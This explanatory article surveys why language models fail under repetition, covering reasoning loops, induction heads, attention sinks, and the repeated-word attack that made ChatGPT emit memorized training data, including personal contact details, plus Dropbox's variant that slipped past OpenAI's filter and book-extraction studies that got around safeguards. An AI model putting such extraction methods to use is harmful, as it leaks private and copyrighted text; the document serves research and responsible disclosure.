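# Repetition as a cause of failure in language models

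## What repetition is and how a language model copies

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Repetition causes models to fail in several ways, and two of the best-known failures look like opposites. In one, a user asks a model to repeat a single word, and the model does so for a while, then produces unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT and two generations of Meta's LLaMA among the models with this fault. In an experiment from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the word "poem" several hundred times before switching to other text.

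In the other failure, the model repeats itself without being asked and cannot stop. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a contest mathematics problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then began restating that each word is its pair of letters in alphabetical order, and never moved on. Such loops still occur in current open models. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes them in reasoning, structured data and calls to software tools.

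Repetition can occur in a prompt, a model's output, an agent's history or the training data. A prompt contains it when a user supplies many examples of the same behavior, or repeats a claim, question or message several times. The output contains it when the model repeats a word on request or a reasoning model loops. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions with software tools, and its history of those actions may include a repeated command that has already failed. Repetition in training data matters most for reasoning loops, because reasoning models learn from examples full of backtracking and second thoughts, which Pipis and colleagues think make loops more likely. Training data also matter for ChatGPT's departures from the repeated word, since some of the text that followed came word for word from its training data.

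A language model computes the next token from its context, a single sequence of tokens that contains the prompt, the output so far and the history of actions.

### How a model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

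At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one token, which is added to the context for the next step. A repeated sentence therefore becomes part of the context the model uses to predict what follows.

Nearly all current models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. From the vector at position *i* the model computes a query $q_i$, and from every position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value flows into position *i*:

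$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first gets about 79% of the weight. If eight more tokens with a score of 0 are added, its share falls to about 42%, although its own score has not changed. A long run of identical tokens can therefore leave little weight for an earlier instruction. Because the weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, models tend to put much of the weight on the first token in the sequence, which is called an attention sink.

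Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel. Each operation is called an attention head and has its own learned queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

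The decoding rule determines which word comes next, given the model's probabilities. For example, after the context "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 25%, "sofa" 10% and "roof" 5%.

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "mat". It involves no chance, so the same context always leads to the same continuation.
- Temperature divides every logit by a number *t* before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution: at *t* = 0.5, "mat" rises from 60% to about 83%. As *t* approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding.
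- Top-p sampling goes down the list from the most probable token until the running total reaches a threshold *p*, discards the rest, and draws at random from what remains. With *p* = 0.9 it keeps "mat", "floor" and "sofa" and drops "roof".

Top-p sampling sometimes leaves only one token to choose from, which matters a good deal for loops. If "mat" had a probability of 92%, it would pass the threshold alone, and sampling would always select it.

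Model developers know that the decoding rule affects repetition. The Chinese company Alibaba recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 for the reasoning mode of its Qwen models, and warns in the documentation that greedy decoding can lead to "endless repetitions".

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's weights (its internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a list on a web page would. To make it an assistant, developers then post-train it on smaller, better data, in Qwen's case to align it with human preferences. They also put conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show whose turn it is, and the model starts writing after the assistant's marker. The model still predicts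 the next token, but post-training changes which tokens are probable after a given context. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data* treats ChatGPT's departure from the repeated word as an escape from post-training back to plain text prediction.

### How a model copies

Some attention heads specialize in copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type that completes a pattern the context has already shown once. If the context contains "A B" and later another "A", these induction heads raise the probability of "B". Two heads in different layers do the work:

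1. In an earlier layer, a head at the position of "B" attends to the token just before it and copies information about "A" into the vector for "B". That vector now encodes both what the token is and what preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "A" computes a query that matches any position whose predecessor was "A". The key at "B" fits, so "B" gets a large share of the attention weight.
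3. The induction head passes on the value from that position, which raises the logit of "B" as the next token.

One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "B" and the second "A" share no information before any attention, so a query from the second "A" has nothing to match at "B" until the earlier head copies information about the first "A" there.

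The rule works for any "A" and "B", including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues use this to define induction heads. They show a model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that ordinary knowledge of language can't help. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second pass, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first pass and makes that token more likely. In real text, the same heads copy whole passages, because each copied token sets up the match for the next one. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they make "sat on the mat" more likely.

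Copying is usually what a reader would want. Many words can follow "New" in English, but in an article that has already mentioned New York, the next word is probably "York". *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about set phrases and the names of people and cities, which recur throughout long documents. Copying matters even more in code, because a variable's name must be spelled the same way each time it appears.

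Copying also seems to underlie in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern or task from examples in its context with no change to its weights. A user can write three English words, each with its French translation, then a fourth English word, and the model will supply the French. The fourth translation appears nowhere in the context, so the model can't have copied it literally. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads also work in a looser way, matching a token that merely resembles "A" and predicting something that resembles "B". They measure in-context learning more broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improves abruptly early in training, in the same short period in which the induction heads form. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the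 improvement shifted to match.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is stronger for small models than for large ones. The researchers tested this directly in small models by removing induction heads, and in-context learning fell sharply, but for large models they had mostly correlations. Later studies removed heads from larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) fell to chance on a sequence-prediction task when all their induction heads were removed, while a model with 3 billion still did somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B learned from ten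 examples to recognize letter patterns such as "XHXH". Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more reduced the share of patterns the model recognized by about 75 percentage points. Some of this drop may reflect general damage, because the altered model also produced broken output. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with a rival explanation, "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task itself.

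The heads that help a model learn a task from examples may also cause its unwanted repetition. Doan and colleagues note that disabling them to stop the repetition also damages the learning.

### The first accounts of repetitive text

Researchers measured repetitive output before anyone had described induction heads. Their models were far weaker than today's, but later work still builds on these early studies. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens for each decoding rule and counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

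| How the text came about | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search (tracks the 16 most probable partial texts) | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Top-p sampling, *p* = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% |
| Human writing | 0.28% |

Sampling from the full distribution repeats least, but its text tends toward gibberish because it too often picks one of the tens of thousands of improbable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to exclude those tokens. The greedy result is more surprising, because it means that text a model rates as highly probable is often text no person would write. They conjectured that people "optimize against stating the obvious", so human writing keeps veering away from the most predictable next word. They also noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred,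 a positive feedback loop that held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones.

Xu and colleagues measured this systematically and named it the self-reinforcement effect, in which another copy of a sentence becomes more probable the more often the sentence already appears in the context. They trained a model of 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fed it sentences repeated 100 times. They then compared each token's probability in later copies with its probability in the first. For instance, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. With more copies, the average probability kept rising, with almost no dips, until it leveled off. Strings of random words also showed the effect, but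 the probability rose faster for real sentences, and fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with.

This gives a simple explanation of why greedy decoding falls into loops. Greedy decoding writes probable sentences, and those reinforce themselves most. Once such a sentence has appeared twice, a third copy is more likely than the second was, and always taking the most probable token provides no way to break the run. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found the same rise in probability in the Pythia models, an open family built for research. Under greedy decoding, 82% of 16,000 ordinary sentence openings led to repetition.

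It is less clear where this tendency comes from. In Wikitext-103, only 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before, so the model is very unlikely to have learned to loop by imitation. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned to copy names and phrases takes the same shortcut with whole sentences, where it does harm. But web text is less clean than Wikipedia, and Pipis and colleagues cite earlier work that found more repetition in the output of models whose training data contained more of it.

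Induction heads seem likely to implement such a shortcut, and attention inside loops partly supports this idea. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that once a loop has set in, some heads stay focused on a short stretch of recent, repeated text. But Mahaut and Franzon complicated this explanation by making Pythia produce identical repeated passages in two ways, either after ordinary prose or after a prompt that already contained the passage twice. The model started out far more confident after the prose, and partly different attention heads supported the repetition in each case.

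## The repeated word that made ChatGPT recite training data

In July 2023 a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it produce passages from its training data. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI has since blocked the request. The researchers published the finding that November in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account and also covers Google's Gemini.

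### What counts as memorized text

A model can output a sentence from its training data without having memorized it. If a user includes the first line of a novel in a prompt and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot can copy it from the prompt. Any good model will also sometimes produce a common phrase by chance. Nasr and colleagues therefore count text as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, exactly match the training data.

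Shorter matches can occur without memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, on Wikipedia passages it had been trained on and similar ones it had never seen. When only ten tokens had to match, it completed the unseen passages about 24% as often as the seen ones. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was text the model could predict without having seen it.

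OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues merged four of the largest public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a 9-terabyte corpus as a substitute. To search it, they built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can then find a passage by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. This method undercounts memorized passages, because ChatGPT was also trained on text outside the corpus. In a sample of 494 outputs, searching the web by hand found about twice as many as searching the corpus did.

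The researchers first measured how much memorized text models produce under ordinary conditions. They gave nine open models random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens of output from each. Between 0.09% and 1.4% of those tokens belonged to memorized passages. With the same kind of prompt, only 0.02% of gpt-3.5-turbo's output was memorized.

Either ChatGPT had memorized very little, or its post-training as a chatbot kept the memorized text from coming out. Results from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, supported the second explanation. At least 0.85% of that model's output was memorized text, about 40 times as much as ChatGPT's.

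### What the repeated word recovered

The researchers use "divergence" for cases where a model performs a repetitive task correctly, then stops doing it but keeps generating text, as gpt-3.5-turbo did with the repeated word. Most of the text that followed was nonsense, but some of it matched the corpus exactly. With $200 of queries, they recovered 27,171 different memorized passages. The model produced memorized text at about 150 times the rate seen with the Wikipedia snippets, and about three times the rate of the related non-chat model.

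The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Others included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a *Nature* article and fragments of JavaScript. The model also produced an exact bitcoin address, a random string it was very unlikely to generate by chance. An automated pattern search found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 (9.5%) of 15,309 divergent outputs. The search makes mistakes, but the researchers report recovering personal details of dozens of people.

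Repeating one word made ChatGPT recite training data over 164 times more often than repeating another, and Nasr and colleagues do not explain why.

More than 93% of the memorized passages appeared only once in the output, which suggests that the model had memorized many more. Nasr and colleagues used a Good-Turing estimate, which calculates how likely the next passage is to be new from how often each one has appeared so far. They did not use the mark-and-recapture method that ecologists use to count fish, which assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, whereas some memorized passages appear far more readily than others. A billion tokens from LLaMA 65B contained 2.9 million different memorized 50-token sequences, and they estimated that further prompting would yield at least 16.7 million.

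### Divergence usually leaks nothing

Nasr and colleagues tried the repeated-word request on 12 open models. All of them diverged, but at very different rates. OPT 1.3B diverged 32.3% of the time, while Pythia 1.4B, a model of almost the same size, diverged 85.3% of the time. Unlike ChatGPT, the open models almost never diverged into memorized text. LLaMA 65B did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases.

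Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, which together yielded text from 23 training documents. Google later repeated this test on newer models and published the results in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In *Retracing the Past* (2025), Ko, Billa and colleagues tried 500 repetition prompts on Llama 2 70B. More than three quarters of the responses diverged, but only 0.2% contained memorized text.

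| Model | Attempts that diverged | Memorized text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 85.3% | under 0.05% of cases | Nasr and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 0.2% of all responses | Ko and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens in divergent outputs | Nasr and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% of divergent text | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Gemini 2.5 models | about 59% | about 0.2% of divergent text | *Gemini 2.5* |

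The studies measure leakage in different units, so the third column gives only a rough comparison, but in every row divergence is common and leakage is rare. A model can stop repeating the word without producing anything it has memorized. An explanation of why models diverge, such as the attention-based one that Yona and colleagues propose, therefore doesn't by itself explain why ChatGPT leaked training data.

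A model can also hold a lot of memorized text that the repeated word fails to bring out, because post-training can hide that text without removing it. The request did not work on gpt-4, but when Nasr and colleagues trained the model a little further, so that it went back to simply continuing text, 11.4% of its output was memorized. For gpt-3.5-turbo the figure was 16.9%, almost six times the share the repeated word had produced.

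### Uncertainty before a leak

Ko and colleagues looked for a sign that separates the few divergences that leak from the many that don't. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token as entropy:

$$H_t=-\sum_{u}p_{t,u}\log_2 p_{t,u}$$

Here $p_{t,u}$ is the probability that the model gives to token *u* at step *t*. Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and about 6.6 bits when a hundred are. While a model repeats a word as asked, its next token is nearly certain, so entropy is low. Before Llama 2 70B began reciting the psalm "The Lord is my shepherd", entropy rose sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Entropy sometimes rose in other divergent outputs too, but typically by less and for fewer tokens.

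Repetition caused so few leaks that this observation rests on very little data. The averages Ko and colleagues report come from two other methods of extracting memorized text. With prompts made of random tokens, entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorized passage, compared with 6.10 bits over the first five tokens of outputs without one. With a model that had received extra training, the gap was much wider, at 7.21 bits compared with 3.81. Both comparisons are imperfect because the five tokens before a memorized passage may come from anywhere in the output.

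Ko and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they designed prompts to keep Llama 2 70B uncertain. The model produced memorized text in 22.2% of its responses to these prompts, compared with 10.8% for random tokens and 8.6% for Wikipedia snippets. Raising uncertainty seems to make leaks more likely, although most of the highly uncertain responses still leaked nothing. They think sustained uncertainty is necessary for this kind of leak but do not claim that it is sufficient.

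One interpretation of these results is that a model may fall back on memorized text when the context doesn't strongly favor any particular continuation. Its training data largely determines which texts it memorizes.

### How repeated documents become memorized

Each copy of a passage in the training data makes the model slightly more likely to produce its tokens in that order. A model can recite a long passage only if nearly every token is close to certain, because the tokens' probabilities multiply. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model will produce the full passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. So a few more copies of a document could be enough for a model that almost never recited a passage to recite it regularly.

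Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, a finding that *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated in research on memorization. Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results for Comma, an open model that was given the beginnings of 1,000 training passages and had to produce the next 50 tokens exactly.

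| Times the passage occurs in the training data | Passages tested | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 938 | 0.9% |
| 2–9 times | 36 | 1.1% |
| 10 times or more | 26 | 48.5% |

The 48.5% figure is imprecise because the last group has only 26 passages, but those passages account for nearly 60% of all the correct continuations.

Training on the same collection several times has a similar effect. Nasr and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained for 1 to 44 passes over their data, and found that more passes led to more memorization. They speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for many passes, which would help explain why it leaked so much more than the open models. OpenAI has not published the details needed to check this.

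The obvious remedy is deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that occurred over 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. When models trained on such data generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of it was copied word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

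However, deduplication can't remove all repetition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on deduplicated data memorize less, but notes that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates. People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate. Two web pages may carry the same article with different dates or a few altered words, and a search for exact copies will keep both. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that such near-copies contribute about 80% as much to memorization as exact ones. Deduplication also doesn't prevent the repetition that occurs when a developer trains a model on the whole collection several times.

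Repeated documents also waste computing power, which gives developers another reason to remove duplicates. In the experiments of *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, while the number of copies varied. A moderate number of copies did the most damage. In the worst case, the largest model tested did only as well as it would have with about two-thirds of the computing power and no repetition.

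### OpenAI's filters

Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and waited 90 days before publishing. By then OpenAI had begun to filter prompts that repeated a single token many times. ChatGPT also started flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out that the terms did not explicitly prohibit such requests.

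The file-storage company Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, soon found that the filter caught the form of repetition described in the research paper but missed others. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how Dropbox's security team used these other forms to extract training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So GPT-4 had earlier resisted only one version of the request. Dropbox notified OpenAI on January 24, 2024, and by January 29 the filter also blocked the new forms.

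Dropbox's evidence is weaker than that of Nasr and colleagues. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software tool's documentation, but the closest match within one sentence was 43 tokens, just short of the usual threshold of 50. GPT-4 recited a passage from Genesis that nearly matched a published translation. But OpenAI confirmed both findings as real vulnerabilities.

Filtering prompts leaves the memorized text in the model. Nasr and colleagues say that OpenAI fixed the specific attack they discovered, but not the general problem of divergence.

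### Leakage from newer models

*Gemini 2.5* suggests that asking a model to repeat a word now recovers little training data of value. Google's newer models still diverged more often than not, but the small amount of memorized text that followed was often boilerplate code or standard web content. Some models refused to repeat the word. Ko and colleagues tried repetition prompts on three of Meta's chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and got no memorized text.

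Google also tested memorization directly by giving its models 50 tokens from each of more than 700,000 training documents and comparing the next 50 tokens they produced with the original text. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced far less than earlier ones, and an automated tool found no personal information in what they did reproduce.

Other methods recover much more. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, without using repeated words. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. In the best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. A direct request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around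 the safeguards of the other two. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce three quarters of a novel, even though it belongs to a family that leaks almost no training data when it diverges. The two results are compatible because Google's tests average over a great many outputs and documents, and a famous book probably appears in training data many times, in whole or in quotation. But a low score on a repeated-word test is a poor measure of how much a model has memorized.

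Estimates of the total amount are harder to trust. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts every match of five words or more. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could supply many of the matching words. In one comparison, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after further training only on artificial stories. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as real memorization. That seems right, since a summary can't supply the exact wording of a whole page.

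Models may also have memorized text that nobody could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely a model must be to generate a 50-token passage from a book before the passage's ordinary predictability can't explain that likelihood. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, so a passage can show clear signs of memorization and still be too improbable to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

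These 2026 extraction studies all used models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how readily newer models leak training data.

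## How repeated tokens are mistaken for the start of a text

Memorization explains what text a model can leak, but not why the model stops repeating a word. Yona and colleagues trace that failure to the attention sink that normally forms on the first token of a text. In LLaMA-2 and three similar models, a word repeated often enough activates the same circuit as the first token does, so the model processes the middle of a long run of repeats as if it were the start of a new text.

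### What attention sinks are for

When the current token is new to the text, an induction head has nothing to copy, but it must still distribute its attention weight among tokens. Putting that weight on the first token does less harm than spreading it over the whole text, which would mix irrelevant information into the current position. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, showed that the first token in Llama 3 8B has a much shorter value vector than the other tokens, so a head that gives it nearly all the weight passes on very little. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats high attention to a token that contributes little as the essential property of a sink.

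Gu and colleagues count an attention head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average. In ordinary text, 92% of heads in LLaMA-2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B meet this standard. With random tokens, about 90% of heads in each model still do.

Models learn this behavior during pretraining. In small models that Gu and colleagues trained themselves, sinks appeared between the 1,000th and 2,000th training step. They then replaced softmax with a function that scores each token independently, so that the weights no longer had to add up to 1. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and the model predicted text almost as well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax model that does well on a simple task, reacting to one trigger token, must put its attention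 on the first token at every position except the trigger. A variant that allowed weights of zero solved the same task without a sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing weight that would otherwise go to distant ones. When they trained a model with 7 billion parameters in the usual way, 46% of its heads had sinks, compared with 1.2% when they trained it only on predictions at least 2,048 tokens into a text.

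### How the first token becomes a sink

Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The circuit that Yona and colleagues describe uses this restriction to make the first token a sink. The circuit also involves the feed-forward network, the other main part of a transformer layer, which processes each position's vector separately after attention. Each of the network's units, called neurons, responds to a particular pattern in the vector and adds a particular set of numbers to it.

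1. The first attention layer marks the first token. In LLaMA-2, a token's query in this layer is a poor match for its own key, so the heads mostly attend to other tokens. The first token has no others available and gets only its own value back. As a result, its vector lands in a different region from the vectors of later tokens, and a single neuron is enough to tell the two groups apart.
2. In the second layer, two "sink neurons" respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the first token's vector. From then on, the token draws a large share of attention.

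According to Sun and colleagues, large numbers have this effect because the model rescales every vector to a standard length before each attention operation. If a few entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing, and the vector comes out nearly the same whichever token it belonged to. Later heads can therefore learn queries that reliably match it. Like Yona and colleagues, they trace the large numbers in LLaMA-2 7B to the second layer's feed-forward network. When Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position, at least 98% of the tokens developed the large numbers in each of the seven models tested.

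These observations don't show whether the first token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself or because of something else about it. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this by forcing the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84% in LLaMA-2 7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Giving the first token's key a different position made little difference in most of the five models.

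### Why repetition sets off the same circuit

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If a text consists only of the word "poem", all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, so their average is that same vector however the head distributes its weights. The head therefore produces the same output for the hundredth "poem" as for a "poem" standing alone. Position information doesn't change this in LLaMA and most other recent open models, because they encode it by rotating the queries and keys, which affects the weights but not the values.

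A real prompt doesn't consist only of the repeated word. It usually begins with a special start token and an instruction, and these do affect the average. But their share of it shrinks as the run gets longer. Yona and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 4.1. Take a sequence $S_n$ with *k* fixed prefix tokens followed by *n* copies of a token *x*, and a sequence $S^*$ that contains *x* alone:

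$$S_n=(p_1,\dots,p_k,\underbrace{x,\dots,x}_{n\text{ times}}),\qquad S^*=(x)$$

If $T(S)_i$ is the vector that the transformer computes for position *i* of a sequence, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\left\lVert T(S_n)_{n+k}-T(S^*)_1\right\rVert=0$$

In words, as the number of repetitions grows, the representation of the last token converges to that of the same token standing alone.

The proof for one layer is short. Let $A_n$ be the total weight that the last token gives to the prefix. The copies of *x* share the remaining $1-A_n$, and all have the same value *v*. The head's output therefore differs from *v* only through the prefix:

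$$\text{output}-v=\sum_{j\le k}a_j\,(v_j-v)$$

If no value vector is longer than *r*, this difference is at most $2rA_n$. The scores that enter the softmax are bounded, so no single token's weight can exceed some constant divided by *n*. With *k* fixed, $A_n$ and the difference therefore both shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*. The proof extends to many layers because a small change in a layer's input changes its output only by a limited amount.

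Suppose the prefix has 10 tokens, and each has a score 2 higher than a repeated token. Its weight is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large, and the prefix as a whole keeps

$$A_n=\frac{10e^2}{10e^2+n}$$

of the attention. That is about 60% after 50 repetitions, 7% after 1,000 and 2% after 4,000. The rate depends heavily on the scores. With an advantage of 5 instead of 2, the prefix would still have about 60% after 1,000 repetitions.

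A theorem about infinitely many repetitions may not matter in a finite context, so Yona and colleagues also measured the convergence in LLaMA-2. They gave the model a short prefix followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", and the first attention layer's output moved clearly toward its output for the word alone.

Kiya and colleagues found that in Llama 3.2 3B, a run of 64 identical tokens with nothing before it produced very large values at every position. When they put a different token in third place, only the two copies before it kept these values. When the different token came first, it became the sink and the copies after it did not. A single different token therefore prevented these values in more than 60 later copies, which fits with the hundreds or thousands of repetitions that Yona and colleagues needed. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but in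 Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B it was weaker and depended on the tokens.

### Removing and patching the sink neurons

The number of repetitions needed to create a sink varied almost ninefold across the four models that Yona and colleagues examined.

| Model | Repetitions needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | one, in the third layer |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | two, in the second layer |
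| Mistral 7B | 1,200 | two, in the second layer |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 | two, in the second layer |

In each model, the repeated word's vector grew longer with more repetitions, until it was about as long as the start token's. To test whether the sink neurons caused this, the researchers set these neurons' output to zero. The vectors of both the start token and the repeated words became much shorter, which is good evidence that the same neurons lengthen both.

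Removing the neurons would also remove the normal sink on the first token, which models need for fluent text. Yona and colleagues therefore designed a narrower patch that records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low, and sets it to that value at every later position. This preserves the first token's sink while preventing that neuron from creating sinks on later tokens.

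The researchers tested three patched models on five standard benchmarks and called the changes in score negligible. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.97 points, for LLaMA-2 on a test of general knowledge, to a loss of 1.83 points, for LLaMA-1 on a test of truthfulness. Mistral lost between about 0.5 and 1.1 points on each benchmark, so the patch may slightly reduce its performance. The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker, because the researchers show a few example outputs but don't report how often the models diverged with and without it.

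Some inputs without repetition also activate the circuit, so a filter that blocks only repeated tokens, like the one OpenAI introduced, does not fully solve the problem.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how a sink leads to leaked training data. Their example of possible leakage is also weak. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia 12B wrote a paragraph about 3D printing that only paraphrased a web page in its training data, so it would not count as memorized text by the 50-token standard.

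In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" created no sink. The theorem covers these words too, so perhaps they need more repetitions than the researchers tried. The way the first attention layer picks out the first token was specific to LLaMA-2. The other models also have sink neurons that respond to repetition, but the step that triggers them must work somewhat differently.

### Models built to avoid sinks

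If the explanation is right, models that distinguish identical tokens, or that don't need attention sinks, should respond differently to repetition. Researchers have tested the first kind of model, but mostly by looking at attention instead of the text the models write.

Gu and colleagues fed several models 64 copies of one token, with nothing before them. In LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, no head kept a sink on the first token. Every copy had acquired the large values, so the attention that normally goes to one position spread over all of them. In GPT-2 XL, 62% of heads still had a sink on the first token, compared with 77% in ordinary text. GPT-2 adds position information directly to each token's vector, so two copies of a token are never quite identical.

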